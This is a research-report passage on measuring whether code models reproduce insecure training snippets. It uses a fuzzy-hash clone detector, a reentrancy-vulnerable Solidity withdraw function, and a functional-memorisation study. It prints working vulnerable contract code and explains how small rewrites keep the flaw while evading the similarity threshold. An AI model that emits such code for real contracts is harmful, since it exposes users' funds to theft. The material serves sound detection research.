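It pays out any balance of at least 100 wei, the smallest unit of ether, using an old way of writing the payment (`call.value`). It sets the balance to zero only afterwards, so it has the reentrancy flaw. Hashing each token with ssdeep's constants gives a fingerprint of 50 characters:

```text
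TMQDZlYZlrCnLVy7QZl8MVn7QrCnLVyLFJnL0VZlZlrCnLVyYV
```

The scores below are illustrative and were calculated from the published description of CCD, not by running the program. They are for the function on its own, with names, numbers, operators and dots counted as tokens and other punctuation left out. Every token of an assignment is hashed separately, which the real program may not do, so its scores might differ somewhat. Each row shows one change to the original.

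| Change | Characters edited | Score | Passes 0.7 | Passes 0.9 | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the function and its variables | 0 | 100 | yes | yes | kept |
| Move the function elsewhere in the contract | 0 | 100 | yes | yes | kept |
| Raise the minimum from 100 to 500 | 2 | 96 | yes | yes | kept |
| Declare `amount` as `uint256` | 6 | 89 | yes | no | kept |
| Use the newer payment syntax | 9 | 84 | yes | no | kept |
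| Move the payment into a helper function | 9 | 82 | yes | no | kept |
| Set the balance to zero before paying | 19 | 62 | no | no | removed |
| Rewrite the whole function | about 27 | about 48 | no | no | kept |

The `uint256` row is the most surprising. In Solidity, `uint` is just a shorter name for `uint256`, so this edit doesn't change the program. But CCD replaces each variable with the name of its declared type, and its description doesn't mention treating the two names as the same. The variable appears three times, which is enough to lower an otherwise identical copy's score below 0.9.

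Moving the payment into a helper function counts as nine edits because CCD compares the original only with the function in the other code that matches it best. The payment tokens are still in the contract, but they are outside that function and so are no longer part of the comparison.

The full rewrite uses the assembly helper `pay` from the Type IV example at the start of this report:

```solidity
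function cashOut() external {
    if (balances[msg.sender] < 100) revert();
    if (!pay(msg.sender, balances[msg.sender])) revert();
    delete balances[msg.sender];
}
```

CCD would reject this version before scoring it, because it contains only about 40% of the original's three-character sequences and the filter requires half.

Small changes also add up. Someone writing the same function today would probably use `uint256`, the newer payment syntax and error messages:

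```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint256 amount = balances[msg.sender];
    require(amount >= 100, "Balance too low");
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok, "Payment failed");
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

This function does the same things in the same order and is just as vulnerable, and a programmer would recognise it at once as an updated copy. It scores 74 with the new type and syntax, and the two error messages reduce that to 67, so CCD would miss it even at the lower threshold.

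A researcher could detect such copies without changing the threshold. Treating `uint` and `uint256` as the same type raises the score from 67 to 75, and also ignoring error messages raises it to 84. Converting the old payment syntax to the new one before hashing would remove most of the remaining difference. These changes discard almost no information that could distinguish snippets, so they should add few false matches.

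### Missed rewrites and matched repairs

CCD can make two opposite errors with adapted code. It can miss a rewritten copy that still has the flaw, and it can match a copy in which a small edit has removed the flaw. There are at least three short ways to repair the original `withdraw`:

| Repair | Score | Passes 0.7 | Passes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the balance to zero before paying | 62 | no | no |
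| Pay with `transfer` instead of `call.value` | 84 | yes | no |
| Add a `nonReentrant` modifier | 98 | yes | yes |

`transfer` limits the recipient's gas, the budget for running code, so the recipient can't call `withdraw` again. The `nonReentrant` modifier locks the function while it is running, but CCD reduces the modifier to a single character. All three repairs stop the attack, but their scores range from 62 to 98 because the score depends on how many characters changed, not on what the changes do. The score also depends on the size of the function. Moving the same line in a function with a 100-character fingerprint would still take 19 edits, but the score would be 81 and the repaired copy would pass the 0.7 threshold.

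A small difference can also make safe code vulnerable. *Combining GPT and Code-Based Similarity Checking for Effective Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Zhang, 2024) describes a flaw in the Redacted Cartel project. Its `transferFrom` function, which lets one account spend another's tokens with permission, was probably a clone of OpenZeppelin's safe version and had nearly the same text. Auditors missed the flaw in several rounds of review, and the project paid the hacker who reported it about $560,000.

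Lowering the threshold makes CCD miss fewer rewrites but match more repairs. At 0.7, it misses the modernised `withdraw` (67) and matches two of the repairs. At 0.65, it finds the modernised version and still matches the same two repairs. At 0.6, it also matches the repair that moves a line, but it still misses the full rewrite. No threshold separates the vulnerable versions from the safe ones, because the lowest-scoring repair in the second table is the one that changes the most text.

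Matching a repaired copy is an easier error to correct than missing a rewrite. A second check for the flaw can remove the repaired copy from the count of reproduced vulnerabilities, but a rewrite that CCD misses never reaches that check. This favors a lower threshold followed by the flaw check, but only up to a point. A lower threshold also lets in code that someone wrote independently, and if that code has the same flaw, the check won't remove it.

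The flaw check also makes mistakes. On whole contracts from SmartBugs Curated, CCC found 28 of the 32 reentrancy flaws and made three false reports. It might do worse on code repaired with `nonReentrant`. Developers usually import that modifier from OpenZeppelin, so the model's output may not include the lock itself.

### Why a model may edit more than a person

Weiss and colleagues accepted that CCD misses full rewrites because they assumed that people who copy a snippet edit it only lightly.

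Other work on Ethereum gives this assumption some support. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (Sannini, Salzano et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 33,073 contracts in which 30.1% of functions were clones and 27.0% were exact duplicates, so about nine clones in ten were exact. *Checking Smart Contracts with Structural Code Embedding* (2020) describes using SmartEmbed to search for copies of 63 known buggy statements. The researchers confirmed 1,163 copies by hand, and 95% were identical to the original or differed only in names, types and fixed values. Both figures probably overstate how lightly people edit copied code, since these searches find lightly edited copies more easily than heavily edited ones.

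A model can edit a snippet as easily as copy it, and several things can lead it to make changes. The user's request may include other code whose names and types the function has to match. The model was trained on newer Solidity as well as the 2017 post, and it may have learned to add error messages and checks because people prefer answers that include them. It might therefore write a modernised version of the old `withdraw` even if it had memorised the original.

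A model may also have been trained on dozens of versions of the same function. It could then learn the steps without favouring any one version, and write them differently each time.

### Copies that keep only the behaviour

The best evidence that this happens comes from Meeus and colleagues, who looked for functions in the training data that a model reproduces with the same behaviour but different text. They tested two sizes of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters), StarCoder and CrystalCoder. All are open models, so the researchers could get their training data and earlier versions.

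For every model, they compared a target, which had trained on the functions being tested, with a reference, usually an earlier version of the same model from before that stage of training. This approximates counterfactual memorisation with a small fraction of the compute needed to train new models.

The functions were 10 to 50 lines long and written in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. The researchers used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to select those with logic that an owner would want to keep confidential, such as pricing rules or the settings of a particular service. They told it to reject textbook algorithms and coursework. Between 7% and 10% of functions passed, and they kept 5,000 per dataset, or fewer for Rust and Go. They gave each model the function's signature (its name and inputs) and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, then let it write the rest with greedy decoding.

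To compare behaviour, a coding agent (Claude Code, running Opus 4.7) built a working environment for each function and designed ten test situations. These covered the function's inputs and anything else it depended on, such as files or a simulated database. The agent then ran the original and both models' versions and recorded everything an outsider could observe, including return values, errors and changes to data. The functional similarity was the share of situations in which the results were identical:

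functional similarity = situations with identical results ÷ valid situations

A result counted only if the original ran in at least eight situations, produced at least two different outcomes, and executed at least 80% of its lines. The agent met these conditions for about 90% of functions, or 80% in Rust. The best procedure the researchers tried without an agent met them for only 12.8% of the Python functions in one dataset, because code taken from real projects rarely runs by itself.

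Meeus and colleagues called a function functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- The target's version had a functional similarity of at least 0.8.
- Its text had a BLEU score below 0.75. BLEU measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share.
- The reference's version had a functional similarity below 0.8.

By this definition, the larger OLMo model had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the selected functions, the smaller one 0.7% to 2.8%, and StarCoder and CrystalCoder 0.3% to 0.5%. The models had memorised 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions near-verbatim, meaning that the target's text reached a BLEU score of 0.75 and the reference's did not.

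For the larger OLMo model, the text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions flagged by running the code. Of the functions the text comparison did flag, 66.9% did not behave like the original. Many of those shared only standard code, documentation or part of the logic with it.

One of the functions calculates sales commissions in three Bulgarian cities, at rates that vary with sales volume. Given only the function's signature, OLMo 3 32B produced the same three cities and nearly all the same rates, but organised the calculation differently. Its answer scored 0.26 on BLEU and 0.8 on functional similarity. The reference model made up rates for American cities, so it's hard to explain OLMo's answer by anything except memory.

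The 92.2% is not an estimate of how many such copies CCD would miss, because BLEU penalises new variable names and missing comments, while CCD ignores both. StarCoder's copy of a function that turns a password into an encryption key had a BLEU score of only 0.23, yet the researchers describe the differences in the code as marginal. CCD might well have matched that copy, but would probably have missed the commission calculator, whose structure changed. Running CCD on the same outputs would show how much of the gap it closes, but someone would first have to adapt its parser to the other languages.

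That key-generating function is also insecure because it uses a fixed salt. A salt should be random for each user so that attackers can't prepare one list of guesses and use it against everyone. StarCoder reproduced the fixed salt, while its reference model just returned the password. This is a documented case of a model reproducing a security weakness from its training data in text that an ordinary similarity measure misses.

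In a contrasting example, OLMo 3 32B reproduced, almost word for word, a function that requests book ratings from the website Goodreads (BLEU score 0.88). The original had a secret access key written directly into the code, but the model replaced it with a variable. A text comparison would report a copy of vulnerable code even though the model had removed the vulnerability.

These two examples do not establish rates. Meeus and colleagues chose functions for their distinctive logic and did not check them for flaws, so the 3.4% figure is weak evidence of how often models reproduce insecure snippets. A typical Q&A answer is less distinctive than a company's pricing rules, but it may have more copies in the training data. None of the functions was in Solidity. The comparison was also imperfect because the target model had trained on more than the tested functions and may have improved at programming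 in general. Some of its matches could be correct guesses that the reference model wasn't good enough to make.

### Other ways to compare code

Running code is slow, so Meeus and colleagues tested whether faster measures could find the same functions. They used 4,510 Python functions, and OLMo 3 32B had reproduced the behaviour of 89 of them. They set each measure's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest.

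| Measure | What it compares | Equivalent functions found |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short runs of tokens | 29% |
| Syntax trees | How the parts of the code fit together | 27% to 30% |
| Data flow | Which values depend on which others | 27% |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each function | 27% to 30% |
| Model judges | Whatever a language model considers relevant | 37% to 68% |

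The first four rows are too close to rank with only 89 positive cases. This is disappointing for syntax trees and embeddings, which researchers designed to match code despite differences in wording. A high syntax-tree score also doesn't mean that code works correctly. In a Rust example, the reference model's function failed every test but scored 0.75, while the target's correct version scored 0.63.

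The best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to decide whether two functions encode the same logic. Its 68% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points and applies only to this dataset. The researchers tried Llama 3.3 70B on the other languages, where it found 26% to 41% of equivalent functions with its best prompt. Newer judges would probably do better, but a study of Solidity would have to measure this.

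Only about 2% of these functions were equivalent to the original, so even with a 1% false-positive rate, just 58% of the best judge's reports would be right.

For Solidity, Sannini and colleagues looked for pairs of functions with similar comments but dissimilar code, on the theory that comments describe what the code is for. In a hand-checked sample of 1,155 pairs, the method had 59% precision and 97% recall. EClone, an older tool that works on compiled code, had 29.6% precision and 88.2% recall, and it doesn't support Solidity versions after 0.4. About three quarters of the functions in Sannini and colleagues' collection had no comments. When a language model wrote summaries for such functions, precision was 75%. For a snippet without comments, the text of the post could be used instead.

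Functions with the same purpose can differ in security. Sannini and colleagues open with two functions that transfer money between accounts. One checks that the payment succeeded, and the other deducts the money even if the payment fails. They found that many pairs of functions with the same purpose reflected different choices about security, structure or running costs. A tool that matches by purpose would therefore often pair a vulnerable snippet with safe code.

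Data-flow scores have a similar weakness. In both the original `withdraw` and the version that zeroes the balance first, the payment depends on the same stored balance. The repair changes only the order of the steps, so a measure based only on data flow may score the two versions the same. CCC's graph also records evaluation order. A researcher could use it to build a structural score that detects the repair and works on incomplete code, though nobody seems to have tried.

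Tests that run the code can miss the flaw as well. If an ordinary user withdraws a deposit, the vulnerable and repaired functions both pay the right amount and leave a balance of zero. They behave differently only when the caller is a contract written to exploit the flaw. Even if two of ten test cases were attacks, the functions could agree in the other eight and reach the 0.8 threshold. The attack needs a separate test that deploys the model's contract on a private test blockchain, attacks it, and checks whether the money disappears.

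In Meeus and colleagues' study, the agent took an average of two to four minutes per function, depending on the language, to test both models' versions. Testing 20,000 outputs at two and a half minutes each would take about 830 hours, or 28 hours with 30 agents running at once. A well-funded study could do this, but it makes more sense to test only the outputs that cheaper methods pick out.

Running CCC directly on the output requires no similarity comparison or reference set. It can flag the full rewrite as easily as a verbatim copy, provided its queries match the pattern. On its own, it measures how often the model writes insecure code but doesn't show where the flaws came from.

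### Adding other measures to the fuzzy hash

A study could first run CCC and keep the outputs it flags, plus a sample of the others to estimate what it missed. CCD would then check the flagged outputs for textual copies of the snippets, after the extra steps for type names, error messages and payment syntax. For flagged outputs without a match, embeddings could find the most similar snippets and a judge could compare each pair in detail.

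Zhang's tool, SimilarGPT, combines embeddings and a judge in much this way, although it compares contracts with safe library code and looks for dangerous differences. On a set with 67 vulnerable functions, it found 38 with the similar code in the prompt and 20 without it, while false reports rose only from 10 to 12. The two runs covered slightly different numbers of functions, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now far outdated. The large gain still suggests that a judge works better with relevant code to compare. Zhang also used other instances of the model to generate arguments for and against each report before a final decision, which reduced the reported false-positive rate from 57% for a single model to 12%.

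Embeddings help here mainly by limiting the number of comparisons. Comparing 8,000 insecure outputs with all 4,596 vulnerable snippets would take nearly 37 million calls to a judge, while comparing each output with its 20 closest snippets would take 160,000. But if the judge wrongly accepts 1% of pairs and its errors are independent, 18% of outputs would get at least one false match, so the judge would need a much stricter threshold.

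The study should also report matches by behaviour separately from matches by text, because shared behaviour is weaker evidence of copying. The prompt usually determines what the code should do. If a user asks for a function that lets depositors withdraw their money, every correct answer will behave roughly the same way, whether or not the model has seen a particular post. Standards also lead to code that behaves alike. *Checking Smart Contracts with Structural Code Embedding* found that 68% of 22,725 contracts implemented ERC-20, the standard set of functions for Ethereum tokens, so thousands of contracts have transfer functions that do the same job. Even in Meeus and colleagues' study of distinctive code, the reference version of OLMo 3 32B, which had not had the extra training, reproduced the behaviour of up to 6.3% of the functions in a dataset.

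Behaviour is also harder to trace to one source. Meeus and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of the Python functions they tested. Functions that the larger OLMo model reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 near-duplicates with similar meaning but different text, and fewer than one with similar text. Functions it did not reproduce had an average of 14 with similar meaning but different text. The model may have learned the logic from all these variants together.

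Shared behaviour is convincing evidence of copying when it includes arbitrary details, such as the commission rates for three Bulgarian cities. A withdrawal function that pays out before updating the balance has no such detail. The case for copying is much stronger if the snippet also has an odd minimum withdrawal or an unusual fee, and a rewritten version repeats it without any hint in the prompt.
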